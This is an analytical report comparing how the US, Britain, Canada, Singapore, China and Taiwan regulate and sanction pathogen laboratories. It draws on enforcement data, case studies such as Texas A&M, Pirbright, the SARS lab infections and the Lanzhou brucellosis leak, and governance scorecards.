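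The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) cannot fine anyone itself. It refers cases to the health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) or to an enforcement office in the agriculture department. The program's *Compliance Infographics* gives examples of what can lead to a referral, such as a suspension, knowingly false information and repeated failure to fix problems. Possible crimes go to the FBI.

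| | Canada | Britain | United States (listed agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the fault | Inspector's order | Improvement notice with a deadline | Inspection findings, then a voluntary corrective plan |
| Stop work | Licence suspension | Prohibition notice | Suspension of all or part of a registration |
| Lose permission | Licence revocation | Loss of the licence or consent, where the work needs one | Revocation |
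| Maximum fine | Set by a court; varies with the offence | Set by a court; no upper limit | $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, per violation, before inflation adjustments |
| Maximum prison term | Ten years for the gravest offences in the 2009 Act | Two years under general workplace-safety law | Five years for breaking the select agent rules |

American regulators can fine a laboratory without a criminal trial. British and Canadian regulators have to persuade a court, which makes fines harder to obtain but makes the case against the laboratory public. Funders can also stop paying, as the US health department did with EcoHealth Alliance.

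Government laboratories largely escape financial penalties. HSE cannot prosecute Crown bodies, which include government departments, and issues a formal censure instead. HHS OIG does not fine federal laboratories, partly because, according to GAO, it considers fines less effective than measures such as corrective plans. If HHS OIG is right, the same argument applies to universities, which it does fine. The agriculture department says it would consider fining a federal laboratory.

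### How often regulators use these powers

GAO counted ten suspensions and revocations up to 2016. Since then, FSAP has suspended the registrations of at least two more laboratories, an Army laboratory in 2019 and the unnamed laboratory in the 2021 letter. It reported no suspensions in 2023 or 2024. Referrals for possible fines have ranged from none to seven a year since 2015.

Fines are also rare. HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins Archive* and later notices describe settlements, in which a laboratory agrees to pay without a finding against it. Most of the laboratories are identified only by a description such as "a Missouri company". These nine settlements total $1.8 million, but the list is not complete.

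| Year | Who paid | Amount | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Virginia corporation | $50,000 | Poor safety and security for a toxin |
| 2008 | Texas A&M University | $1,000,000 | Numerous violations |
| 2009 | Missouri company | $110,000 | Three unauthorised transfers and misleading paperwork |
| 2010 | South Dakota laboratory | $40,000 | Unauthorised access and unsecured cold storage |
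| 2014 | Arizona research university | $165,000 | Inaccurate inventory and inadequate containment |
| 2017 | Michigan laboratory | $55,000 | Access by a person without clearance |
| 2017 | Utah laboratory | $250,000 | Access by a person without clearance |
| 2018 | Florida laboratory | $100,000 | Sending a toxin to an unregistered recipient |
| 2022 | Wisconsin laboratory | $30,000 | Access by two people without current clearance |

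Most of these allegations concern access, storage or transfers, which fits a law that Congress wrote to prevent theft and terrorism. An employer is unlikely to face a fine if a worker catches an infection through an honest mistake and the employer reports it.

Settlement amounts are hard to predict. The Michigan and Utah laboratories settled nearly identical allegations a day apart in August 2017, but one paid more than four times as much as the other. HHS OIG's *Utah Laboratory Settles Case Involving Select Agent Regulations* (2017) and *Michigan Laboratory Settles Case Involving Select Agent Regulations* (2017) each describes access by one person who lacked clearance and later turned out to be legally barred from handling listed agents, and neither explains the difference in payment. The Wisconsin laboratory may have paid less because its breach was milder. HHS OIG's *Wisconsin Laboratory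 Agrees to Pay $30,000* (2022) alleges only that two people lacked a current clearance, perhaps because theirs had expired.

Delay may cost a large university more than any of these fines except the one in Texas. Representatives of one laboratory, which had apparently broken no rule, told GAO that it lost a grant because FSAP took over a year to approve a change to its registration.

Criminal cases are even rarer. FSAP shared 16 security matters with the FBI in 2023, seven of which were considered for criminal investigation. The best-known prosecution involved Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, who reported vials missing in January 2003. The jury cleared him of lying to the FBI about the vials but convicted him of other offences, mostly concerning money from research contracts, and he went to prison. Scientists who find a gap in an inventory might conclude from his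 case that reporting it is dangerous.

Britain and Canada publish less data that can be used to count enforcement actions. Britain's HSE lists individual enforcement notices and prosecutions on its website, but there seems to be no official annual total for pathogen laboratories. Canada does not appear to have prosecuted anyone under the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act since licensing began. Its regulator mostly publishes figures on how quickly laboratories correct faults, and laboratories rarely miss the deadline.

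### Texas A&M: a watchdog finds what inspectors missed

In February 2006 a Texas A&M researcher helped with an experiment that sprayed *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long feverish illness, into a chamber. She normally worked with tuberculosis, and nobody had trained her for *Brucella*. Her loose-fitting glasses were adequate for tuberculosis, which people usually catch by breathing it in, but *Brucella* can also enter through the eyes. She became infected while cleaning the chamber.

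GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007) reports that CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days after the exposure. They recorded 47 departures from the rules, but none of the violations that emerged later. They could not have known about the infection, because the researcher did not fall ill until more than six weeks after the experiment. A doctor first diagnosed flu, and a state laboratory confirmed brucellosis in April.

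The infected worker told the university, which was legally required to tell CDC but did not. In November 2006, GAO investigators visited and asked the officials who knew about the case whether any worker had been exposed to a listed agent. The officials did not mention it. About a year after the infection, the Sunshine Project, a campaign group that had been requesting biosafety committees' minutes, found the case in records it had requested for another purpose. The university then notified CDC.

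CDC's investigation found that the university was not authorised to spray *Brucella*. Vials and animals were missing, people without approval had access to listed agents, and blood tests suggested that other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. On 20 April 2007 CDC stopped all *Brucella* work in the affected laboratory and all spraying of listed agents at the university. It later extended the order to all work with listed agents on campus, the first time it had stopped an entire institution's work under these rules.

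Texas A&M paid $1 million in 2008, the largest penalty under the select agent rules up to then, according to American School & University's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab violations*. Most earlier fines had been between about $12,000 and $50,000. The amount was the legal maximum for two violations, but HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins* says the university had been accused of numerous violations. In The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*, the university's president, Elsa Murano, said the university had proposed the amount itself so that other institutions would know what to expect.

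Punishment alone would not have solved the problem. The university's biosafety officer was an industrial hygienist with no biosafety training, who took on the extra job when his predecessor retired. He was also deputy to the official responsible for dealing with CDC, but told GAO he did not know what that involved. Carelessness and inexperience probably explain part of the silence, but not why officials who knew of the infection failed to mention it when GAO asked.

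### Fort Detrick: inspectors close an Army laboratory

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, studies some of the most dangerous pathogens, including Ebola virus. In May 2018 a storm flooded the steam plant that sterilised its waste water. Work stopped for months, until the institute brought in a chemical system that required new procedures in the laboratories.

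CDC inspectors visited in June 2019. As Denise Grady reported in the New York Times that August, they found staff were not following the new procedures consistently and the chemical system had mechanical faults and leaks. The Army said the leaks had stayed inside the laboratory and nothing dangerous had escaped. In July, CDC halted the institute's research with listed agents. The institute restarted some of this work in November 2019 and resumed full operations in spring 2020.

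In this case the regulator found the breach itself, before anyone was known to have been harmed, and was willing to stop work at one of the government's most important biodefence laboratories. HHS OIG's policy ruled out a fine, but losing several months of research was probably a heavier penalty than most of the fines in the table.

### The 2025 halt: an owner stops its own laboratory

At the end of April 2025, NIH stopped all research at its Integrated Research Facility, a separate high-containment laboratory on the same Army base. It called the halt a safety stand-down and restricted entry to essential staff. NIH blamed "personnel issues involving contract staff" that had compromised the facility's safety culture, but did not say who had discovered them. Fox News, citing an unnamed official, reported that one worker had damaged another's protective equipment and that the facility's director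 had failed to report it. The director went on leave. The Fox News account rests on an anonymous source, so it is weaker evidence than the inspection findings in the other two cases.

The laboratory's owner made this decision; it was not an FSAP sanction. An owner can act faster than a regulator because it needs no legal grounds to pause its own work, and it can choose how much to explain. The allegation implies that people in the building knew of the problem for some time before managers acted. If so, outside inspectors would have had little chance of finding it, because their checklists do not cover quarrels between colleagues.

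### Why nobody was prosecuted after Pirbright

The 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak cost far more than any of these American cases, but it led to no prosecution. Surrey County Council, the local authority responsible for the decision, concluded that it did not have enough evidence.

To win a criminal case, the council would have had to prove that a particular organisation had broken a particular duty, and investigators could not tell whether the virus came from the institute or from Merial. Defra's Nick Coulson told MPs in March 2008 that there was a likely sequence of events but that "we will never exactly know what happened".

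Either organisation could also have pointed out in its defence that Defra had known about the doubtful drains since 2004 and kept licensing the site. In the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Examination of Witnesses* (2008), the chairman said he found it "staggering" that the body that licensed and inspected the site was not somehow responsible for the outcome.

Prosecution works badly when several organisations share a hazard and the evidence is gone. An improvement notice would have been a better way to deal with the drains, because an inspector only has to show that the pipe is unsafe, not that it caused an outbreak. But Defra had no power to issue one in 2007.

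### High compliance or weak enforcement?

One argument that compliance is high is the laboratories' safety record. FSAP says that since 2003 no laboratory worker has died, and no member of the public has fallen ill, because of work with listed agents in regulated laboratories. Deaths are difficult to hide, so this is fairly good evidence that serious harm is rare. It is weaker evidence that FSAP is the reason, because such deaths might have been rare anyway.

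*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study of FSAP for an AI policy institute, argues that the program has had a positive effect. It reports that FSAP had suspended or revoked about ten registrations by 2016, when roughly 300 laboratories were registered, and had prevented about ten hazardous experiments by late 2021. Three former CDC officials interviewed for the study thought registration very effective, but they used to run inspections and might be expected to think so. The suspensions show that some laboratories behave badly enough to need stopping. But ten in fourteen years is about one laboratory in 400 each year, and we can't tell from that rate how many others deserved the same treatment.

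FSAP's 2024 report makes a weaker argument, that most registered laboratories comply, "as evidenced by the small number of compliance issues identified". That follows only if inspectors find most of the problems. Texas A&M had a serious unreported infection two weeks before an inspection, and nobody outside the university found out for a year. In November 2016 the Department of Homeland Security discovered that a private laboratory had been sending it a toxic form of the poison ricin since 2011. *Florida Lab Pays $100K to Settle Claims of Violating Bioterrorism Law* (G2 Intelligence, 2018) may describe the same case, though neither account names the laboratory. If so, the customer found the violation after five years, and the penalty came almost two years later.

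Laboratories can also leave the program, and 105 withdrew their registrations between 2015 and 2024, far more than had them suspended or revoked. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed listed agents. Some of the others may have left to avoid a sanction, but the published figures do not show whether any did.

Enforcement was also inconsistent. GAO found that FSAP had referred some violations to investigators but not other, similar ones. In 2017 the program adopted written guidance that matches enforcement options to the severity of a breach, which should reduce the inconsistency. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether it has, because so few cases now reach the more severe options.

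The evidence suggests that weak detection is a bigger problem than lenient punishment. CDC shut down research at a university and at an Army institute once it knew what was wrong. It was much less successful at finding problems that laboratories did not report. Higher maximum fines would do little to fix this and could make it worse by giving managers more reason to hide an accident. GAO reported that institutions already feared bad publicity and closer scrutiny from their funders.

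### Does inspection itself prevent harm?

If detection is the weak point, more inspections are an obvious remedy. The best evidence that inspections reduce injuries comes from a study of ordinary workplaces in California, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, which David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson published in *Science* in 2012.

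Regulators usually inspect the workplaces that worry them most, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries, and a simple comparison with uninspected ones would make inspections look harmful. California's workplace-safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection. The researchers compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Because the selection was random, later differences between the groups are probably due to the inspections.

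Injury rates fell by 9.4% more in the inspected workplaces than in the others (plausible range about 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close. This is evidence against the common complaint that inspections damage businesses, at least for the kinds of company in the study.

The result probably applies best to everyday laboratory accidents. Most recorded infections come from procedural errors, and an inspector who checks gloves and cabinets could reduce them much as a factory inspector reduces cuts and falls. Canadian risk group 2 laboratories are the closest match, because many go years without a visit. If inspections had the same effect there, and every laboratory received one, Canada might have had about seven fewer exposure incidents than the 71 it recorded in 2024. The annual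 count often changes by more than that, so the regulator might not notice the improvement.

The California study's findings apply less to American laboratories with listed agents. FSAP already inspects these laboratories at least every three years, so an extra visit should achieve less than a first visit to a neglected workplace. The study also measured injuries through workers' compensation claims, which are a poor guide to laboratory infections that nobody recognises or reports.

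The comparison of 818 workplaces is weakest as a guide to catastrophic escapes, because it cannot show whether inspections prevent an event that might happen once in decades. A general safety inspector may also lack the expertise to find the faults that cause such an escape. At Pirbright, for example, checking workers' gloves would not have revealed the problems with the drains.

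## What did governments change after the SARS laboratory infections?

Governments often rewrite their pathogen rules after an accident, as Britain did after Pirbright. SARS allows an unusually close comparison of their responses, because it infected laboratory staff under three governments within a year. SARS is a severe pneumonia that reached 29 countries in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774 people. On 5 July 2003 WHO announced that the virus had stopped spreading between people. *Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS* counts 13 later cases linked to laboratories. Six people caught the virus at work, and seven caught it from them, directly or through someone else.

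### Singapore, Taipei and Beijing

The first patient was a doctoral student in Singapore who was working on West Nile virus. He handled samples of it on 23 August 2003 at the Environmental Health Institute, a government laboratory, and fell ill three and a half days later, according to CIDRAP's *Singapore man acquired SARS in government lab, panel says*. The institute mainly studied insect-borne diseases, but during the epidemic it had agreed to grow live SARS virus so that researchers could develop diagnostic kits, as the Singapore Government's *ENV/NEA Statement on Report of the Review Panel on New SARS Case* explains. The SARS virus got into the student's samples.

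Singapore's health ministry appointed 11 experts to investigate the infection, including staff from WHO and the US CDC. The laboratory answered to the environment ministry, so the health ministry was not investigating itself. The panel criticised the laboratory's record-keeping and training. It also recommended destroying all the laboratory's virus stocks in case SARS had contaminated other specimens, according to TerraDaily. The health ministry released the full report on 23 September, 15 days after tests confirmed the infection (*The Review Panel On New SARS Case And Biosafety*, 2003).

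In December a military scientist, Lieutenant-Colonel Chan, found a leaking waste bag in Taiwan's only BSL-4 laboratory. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026) report in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* that he was in a hurry to travel and cleaned up the spill without proper protective equipment. He flew to a conference in Singapore and fell ill on the day he came home. When investigators presented their preliminary findings, one of them, Chang Shang-tsun, declined to say whether the scientist had run the laboratory properly. "You can't blame him. His workload was very heavy," he told reporters, according to the Associated Press. The workload may excuse the scientist, but whoever set it is open to criticism. WHO later found that staff worked shifts of 12 to 14 hours and that the laboratory had no procedure for reporting incidents.

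Only the Beijing infections spread to other people. A graduate student at the National Institute of Virology, who did not work with SARS, fell ill in March 2004 and travelled home by train. Her mother nursed her, caught the disease and died. A hospital nurse also caught it from the student and passed it to five people. A second researcher from the institute fell ill in April. China reported the outbreak on 22 April and closed the institute the next day.

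In May, antibody tests showed that two more of the institute's researchers had been infected. Both had been in hospital in February. If anyone had recognised their cases then, the institute could have stopped the work before the later infections. Dhawan and colleagues suggest that the institute may have known about them and not disclosed them. That is possible, but doctors might also have seen nothing unusual in two winter cases of pneumonia.

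| | Singapore | Taiwan | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Environmental Health Institute, BSL-3 | Military Institute of Preventive Medicine, BSL-4 | A general laboratory at the National Institute of Virology |
| Most likely lapse | SARS virus contaminated another virus sample | Hasty cleaning of a leak | Researchers used supposedly killed virus without testing it |
| Infected at work | 1 | 1 | 4 |
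| Infected outside the laboratory | 0 | 0 | 7, one of whom died |
| Investigators | Expert panel with WHO and US members | Panel that Taiwan's disease-control agency appointed; WHO | Health ministry, with WHO |
| Early disclosure | Full report | Preliminary findings at a press conference | Status report in July 2004; WHO did not receive all the details |

The lapse in the Beijing column is WHO's best explanation. In May 2004 WHO said that investigators might never determine the exact cause, according to *China's Latest SARS Outbreak Has Ended, U.N. Health Agency Says* (2004). By July it thought the most likely source was virus that a BSL-3 laboratory at the institute had tried to inactivate, but it did not rule out others. In the same July statement, reprinted in Infection Control Today (2004), WHO praised China for tracing contacts within hours of raising the alarm.

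Beijing had warning from the earlier cases. Seven months before, Singapore had published a report on a student who caught SARS while working on something else. After the Taiwan case, WHO said that laboratories might now be the greatest SARS risk and urged countries to list those that held the virus, according to UN News' *WHO urges precautions in labs after worker in Taiwan, China, gets SARS*.

### Singapore writes a statute

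The Singapore panel had recommended a national law, certification of laboratories and regular audits. Singapore's *Biological Agents and Toxins Act 2005* took effect on 3 January 2006, 27 months after the panel reported. It regulates the possession, use, import and transport of agents and toxins, and sorts them into five schedules by risk. A Director-General grants approvals. The Act also covers inactivated agents, which WHO suspected as the source of the Beijing infections.

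Under the Act, Singapore certifies facilities and expects them to appoint a biosafety committee and a coordinator, keep records and report to the authorities. Officers may enter and search a laboratory, seize material and order work to stop. Diagnostic laboratories are largely outside the system, as in Canada. The Singapore Ministry of Health's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* states that directors of facilities that only diagnose disease need not register or inform the ministry.

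Singapore's Ministry of Health drew on advice from a committee that included hospitals, universities and the national defence laboratories, according to its *About BATA*. These members knew how laboratories work, but they had an interest in keeping the rules manageable.

### China licenses the experiment

China acted faster. Its cabinet, the State Council, issued *病原微生物实验室生物安全管理条例* (2004), a regulation on the biosafety of pathogen laboratories, on 12 November 2004, less than seven months after China reported the outbreak. Until then the health, agriculture and science ministries had each written their own rules, according to China Daily's *New regulations on lab safety kick off* (2004).

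The regulation sorts laboratories into four levels. Those at levels 1 and 2 may not experiment on the most dangerous pathogens. Those at levels 3 and 4 need specific permission from the health or veterinary authorities to do so, and must report their results when the work ends. Health authorities supervise laboratories working on human disease, veterinary authorities supervise those working on animal disease, and local governments share the job. On paper, China therefore controls individual high-risk experiments more directly than Canada does.

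The arrangement is weaker on independence because the health ministry also oversaw the disease-control centre that ran the Beijing institute. The regulator and the laboratory therefore stayed in one hierarchy, as they do in Winnipeg. WHO had advised countries to set up an independent body to help investigate accidents.

A laboratory must report an accident to its superiors, and the heads of the laboratory and of the institution that owns it are personally accountable for it. The government had already applied this principle after the Beijing infections, when the disease-control centre's director and deputy director resigned and the authorities dismissed the virology institute's head, its deputy head and the laboratory's director. Personal accountability gives managers a strong reason to prevent accidents, but they may also fear losing their jobs if they report one. Canada's law tries to reduce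 that fear.

China has kept changing its rules. In 2018 the State Council stopped requiring laboratories to hold a qualification certificate for high-risk work, but kept the approval of experiments. A level 3 or 4 laboratory that experiments without approval receives a warning and an order to stop, and must destroy the microbes or hand them over. If disease spreads as a result, the institution that set up the laboratory must remove or dismiss those responsible, who may also face prosecution. In 2020 China passed a Biosecurity Law with a chapter on pathogen laboratories. The *Administrative Measures for the Approval of Laboratory Activities* (2025), which took effect on 1 July 2025, set new rules for approving work with highly pathogenic microbes that infect people.

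China has also extended routine checks to less dangerous work. In November 2025 the Shandong Provincial Health Commission's *病原微生物实验室备案及日常监管现场核查工作指引* (2025) gave officials a procedure for visiting level 1 and 2 laboratories when they register.

### Taiwan amends its disease-control rules

Taiwan closed all its SARS research laboratories after the December infection, according to VOA's *Health Officials on Alert After SAR Case Reported in Taiwan* (2003). It regulates laboratories through rules under its Communicable Disease Control Act rather than a separate laboratory statute, and health officials can revise those rules without a new law.

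For years Taiwan had one regulation for both laboratory materials and the collection of specimens from patients. On 11 March 2014, more than ten years after the infection, it announced a regulation for laboratory materials alone, according to Wu, Tsai and Tseng's *Changes and Prospects of Infectious Biological Materials Management in Taiwan*. In 2019 it strengthened controls on a list of 40 especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, an approach close to the American one. Local officials do some of the licensing. An institution that wants to import or export a risk group 2 organism must have a biosafety officer and get approval from the local health bureau, according to a 2022 notice circulated by NTUST, a university in Taipei.

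### What the three responses have in common

The link between the infections and new law is clearest in Singapore, where the panel asked for a law and the government passed one. In China, the timing and the official explanation both suggest that the Beijing infections prompted the new regulation. The form of the response seems to have depended on the rules each government already had. Singapore wrote a statute, China's cabinet replaced scattered ministry rules with a single regulation, and Taiwan revised rules under an existing act.

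But all three had just been through an epidemic that killed hundreds of their people in total, so a vote for stricter biosafety would have been easy to win in 2004 even without a laboratory accident. A country that had escaped SARS might have done less.

The comparison cannot show which law works best. Singapore had only three or four BSL-3 laboratories in 2003, depending on the source, while China began building a national network of high-containment laboratories in 2004. China is therefore likely to have more accidents even if its staff are equally careful. The countries also differ in what they disclose, which affects any ranking based on published documents.

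There is little evidence about how well oversight in Singapore and Taiwan performed later. In July 2014, after the US CDC sent possibly live anthrax samples to lower-containment laboratories, *Compliance to the Biological Agents and Toxins Act* (2014), from Singapore's Ministry of Health, reminded local laboratories to inactivate agents thoroughly. The ministry was evidently monitoring foreign accidents, but it does not appear to publish a count of domestic ones.

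In Taiwan, a graduate student caught dengue in 2004 after infected mosquitoes escaped from a badly designed laboratory, according to *Dengue Virus Biosafety*. In April 2025 a whistle-blower alleged that the vaccine maker Adimmune had left 120 laboratory rats untended for three days during a typhoon. The health minister said the company could be fined up to NT$2 million (about US$62,000) if it had broken the safety rules, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The alleged breach mainly concerned sanitation, but it took nine months to become public, through an employee and a magazine.

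### Lanzhou, 2019

The largest later accident in any of the three places happened at a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, in north-west China. From 24 July to 20 August 2019, the state-owned Lanzhou Biopharmaceutical Plant used expired disinfectant while making a *Brucella* vaccine for animals. Live bacteria left the plant in its waste gas and drifted downwind.

The first known victims worked at a nearby veterinary research institute. Caixin Global's *Brucellosis Outbreak Reported in Northwest China Veterinary Institute* (2019) reported that on 6 December the institute announced that four students had brucellosis and 61 other people had antibodies. The institute closed the affected laboratories. The factory shut on 7 December, so officials presumably already suspected it. Yet China Daily's *Better biosafety oversight planned after outbreak* (2019) reported that the following week the provincial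 health commission was still urging laboratory workers to follow safety rules and protect themselves.

In late December the commission publicly blamed the factory. On 27 December a notice went up in a community less than 100 metres from the factory's front door, advising residents to get free tests, according to Caixin Global's *Fear of Brucellosis Outbreak Drains Holiday Cheer in Lanzhou* (2020). The leak had ended more than four months earlier. Antibiotics can treat brucellosis, so the delay mattered to anyone already ill who did not know why.

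| Announced | People who tested positive | People tested |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2019 | 203 | Not stated |
| September 2020 | 3,245 | More than 21,800 |
| Early November 2020 | 6,620 | About 55,000 |
| End of November 2020 | 10,528 | 68,571 |

Dhawan and colleagues write that transmission continued for at least a year. The rising number of positive tests is weak evidence for that, because *Brucella* rarely passes between people and the city was testing many more people. Many of those who tested positive had antibodies and may never have felt ill, and the authorities reported no deaths. It is harder to explain why about 3,900 of the final 13,600 or so tests (29%) were positive, compared with 12% of the tests up to early November. The city may have counted differently, or it may have reached a more heavily exposed group late.

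The authorities revoked the factory's licence to make brucellosis vaccines in January 2020, according to Yicai Global's *China's Lanzhou Reports Over 3,200 Brucellosis Cases Due to Vaccine Lab Fumes*, and later set aside money for compensation. Officials had therefore named the source within about a month of the first cases, but took nine months to confirm thousands of infections. Dhawan and colleagues also criticise the shortage of official clinical data, which leaves outsiders unable to tell how many people became seriously ill.

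The 2004 regulation names research, teaching, testing and diagnosis, but not manufacturing, so the Lanzhou factory leak does not prove that it failed. Singapore's Act, by contrast, restricts large-scale production of the more dangerous agents it covers. The stronger criticism is that a similar accident had already happened in the same province in 2017, when 51 animal-health workers tested positive after exposure to another *Brucella* vaccine. In December 2020, a year after the Lanzhou factory closed, 61 workers tested positive at a biological products company in Chongqing. Dhawan and colleagues cite improper handling and ineffective protective equipment there.

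## Can the quality of national biosafety governance be measured?

Singapore, China and Taiwan all tightened their rules after the SARS infections, but their accident records are too sparse to show whose rules work best. The usual alternative is to score the rules themselves. Several organisations do this, and their scores for the same country can differ widely.

### What the scorecards count

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index ranks 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. Two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, produce it with the research company Economist Impact. The Index has 171 questions grouped into 37 indicators, three of which are biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use research, according to Economist Impact's *GHS Index Methodology* (2021). Eighty researchers collected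 the answers, advised by 18 experts from 13 countries, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *2021 Global Health Security Index Finds All Countries Remain Dangerously Unprepared* (2021). The researchers used only public sources, partly to spare governments the paperwork and partly to encourage them to publish more.

Half of the biosafety indicator covers the national system, meaning whether a biosafety law exists and whether an agency enforces it. The other half covers training and practices. The biosecurity indicator also covers staff vetting, transport and exports. The Index scores most answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, then converts the results to a scale from 0 to 100.

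The GHS Index's *United Kingdom* (2021), which gives the evidence behind the British scores, shows how a yes can rest on inference. One question asks whether the government keeps a current record of the facilities that hold especially dangerous pathogens. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, laboratories that want to hold listed pathogens must notify the Home Office (the interior ministry) and are inspected every year by a police security adviser. The researchers awarded the mark without seeing such a record. They inferred from these legal requirements that the Home Office must have one, which is probably right.

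The WHO's Joint External Evaluation relies less on published documents. A government first assesses itself, then a visiting team of foreign experts discusses the evidence with officials and agrees on scores from 1 to 5. In 2018 Canada received 5 for its national biosafety and biosecurity system and 4 for training. Its weakness is that it is voluntary. In the 2021 GHS Index, Britain and China scored zero for completing and publishing this evaluation and its veterinary counterpart, while Canada and the United States received half marks. Britain had, however, invited an outside team for a trial run under a related scheme, which produced the UK Department of Health's *Global Health Security Agenda Pilot Assessment of the United Kingdom* (2015).

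The third instrument covers only the 27 countries that have a BSL-4 laboratory or plan to build one. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* gives each country up to 20 points for biosafety, 18 for biosecurity and 10 for oversight of dual-use research. A country earns points for laws, regulations and other binding measures but none for voluntary guidance. The report warns that the score does not measure how rigorously a country applies its laws or how well laboratories comply.

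The GHS scores below come from the Index's 2021 country summaries for *Canada*, the *United Kingdom*, the *United States of America* and *China*. The 2021 edition was still the latest on the Index's website in August 2026, so these scores predate this year's changes to Canadian and American rules.

| | Canada | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHS Index: biosafety (world average 20.9) | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
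| GHS Index: biosecurity (average 18.7) | 86.7 | 69.3 | 89.3 | 52 |
| GHS Index: dual-use research (average 2.6) | 50 | 33.3 | 50 | 0 |
| GHS Index: overall rank of 195 | 4th | 7th | 1st | 52nd |
| Global BioLabs: biosafety, of 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 18 |
| Global BioLabs: biosecurity, of 18 | 17 | 17 | 18 | 15 |
| Global BioLabs: dual-use research, of 10 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Global BioLabs: total, of 48 | 46 | 40 | 42 | 33 |

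### Why the scores disagree

The GHS Index gives Britain half marks for biosafety, while King's College London gives it 18 out of 20. Britain has a biosafety law and an enforcing agency, so it must have lost the other half of the GHS marks on training. Yet King's College London gave Britain its point for training, and the GHS researchers noted that British regulations cover the subject. The index presumably requires something more specific, such as a standard national curriculum. This one narrow question put Britain, which has specialist inspectors and decades of licensing experience, 50 points behind the United States, which has no general biosafety law.

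The two scorecards also disagree on whether the United States has a national agency overseeing biosafety. The GHS Index gives the country full marks for biosafety, a score that requires an agency that enforces biosafety law. King's College London took away a point because it found no national oversight body. Both answers are defensible because a yes-or-no question cannot record partial oversight. The Federal Select Agent Program enforces the law on listed agents, but nobody enforces biosafety for the rest.

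Scores also depend on how items are weighted. Canada leads the United States by four points in the Global BioLabs total. A national law on dual-use research is worth four points, while most other items are worth one, and Canada is the only one of the 27 countries with such a law. If that item were worth one point, Canada would lead by a single point. The score also overstates the law's strength, since a Canadian scientist who plans to make a pathogen more dangerous must notify the licence holder and the safety officer but not the government.

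A country's score can change more because the method was revised than because the country changed. The GHS Index's earlier profile, *United States*, gives the country 83.5 overall. In 2021 the producers added questions, gave all six categories equal weight and rescored 2019 by the new method. The rescored categories average about 76.2, and the 2021 score was 75.9. The revision therefore lowered the US score by about seven points, compared with about 0.3 for two years of real events.

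Some governments also had less opportunity than others to correct mistakes, or made less use of it. The GHS Index (2021) acknowledges 19 countries for answering its request for data. Canada is among them, but Britain, the United States and China are not.

King's College London drew its criteria partly from the GHS Index and the WHO evaluation, and GAO consulted both when it searched for documents, so agreement between the scorecards is not independent confirmation of their findings.

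### GAO's comparison with American practice

GAO published its own comparison in February 2026. It compared ten components of the main American biosafety manual with the public laws, regulations and guidelines of ten members of the G20 group of major economies, which include the European Union and the African Union. The components were risk assessment, a biosafety programme, a biosecurity programme, occupational health, emergency response, institutional policies, research review, training, inventory and transport. For each one, GAO rated each member's documents as comparable, somewhat comparable or not comparable to the American text.

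| G20 member | Comparable | Somewhat comparable | Not comparable | Global BioLabs biosafety score, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| European Union | 9 | 1 | 0 | Not scored |
| China | 7 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| India | 7 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Mexico | 7 | 3 | 0 | Not scored |
| Britain | 7 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Australia | 4 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| South Africa | 4 | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| African Union | 1 | 5 | 4 | Not scored |
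| Japan | 0 | 0 | 10 | 19 |

Japan and India nearly swap places between the two instruments. GAO excluded documents that cover only some organisms, such as Japan's rules on genetically modified ones, and found no other comparable Japanese documents. King's College London scored Japan level with the United States. India's documents closely resemble the American manual, but they probably consist largely of guidance, for which King's College London gives no credit. Neither result shows which country's laboratories are safer. Japanese officials told GAO that research institutes generally take the genetic modification rules into account for other work.

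GAO also examined the extra precautions that American rules require for high-risk agents and research, such as government vetting of staff, annual drills and detailed inventories. These apply to nine of the ten components. Canada's documents were comparable on seven of the nine, and Australia's and China's on six each. No other member's documents were comparable on most of the nine. GAO found no requirement for drills or an annual review of biosafety plans in Canada's documents, and no security assessments of individual staff in China's.

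Some of the missing matches may reflect secrecy, since GAO acknowledged that members may withhold documents on high-risk agents. Britain is a likely example, because its detailed security guidance for laboratories holding listed pathogens has restricted circulation.

GAO did not examine whether any member implements or enforces its rules, or judge whose rules are better. It compared members' rules with American practice, so the comparison measures resemblance to the United States. Britain gets no credit for requiring a regulator's consent before the most hazardous genetic engineering, because the American manual has no equivalent. The manual is advisory, so Canada's binding rules cover much that American laboratories may legally ignore. GAO also took some of the extra precautions in its comparison from dual-use research policies of 2012 and 2014, which the July 2026 policy has overtaken.

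An official drafting a law can use GAO's comparison to see which subjects another country's documents leave out, but not to find out which country has fewer accidents.

### Do high scores predict good results?

The first GHS Index ranked the United States first and Britain second, months before COVID-19 arrived. By 2021 the United States had reported more cases and deaths than any other country, according to the GHS Index itself. Devex's *World 'dangerously unprepared' for future pandemics, 2021 GHS Index finds* (2021) concluded that a high score "doesn't guarantee a robust response in a crisis".

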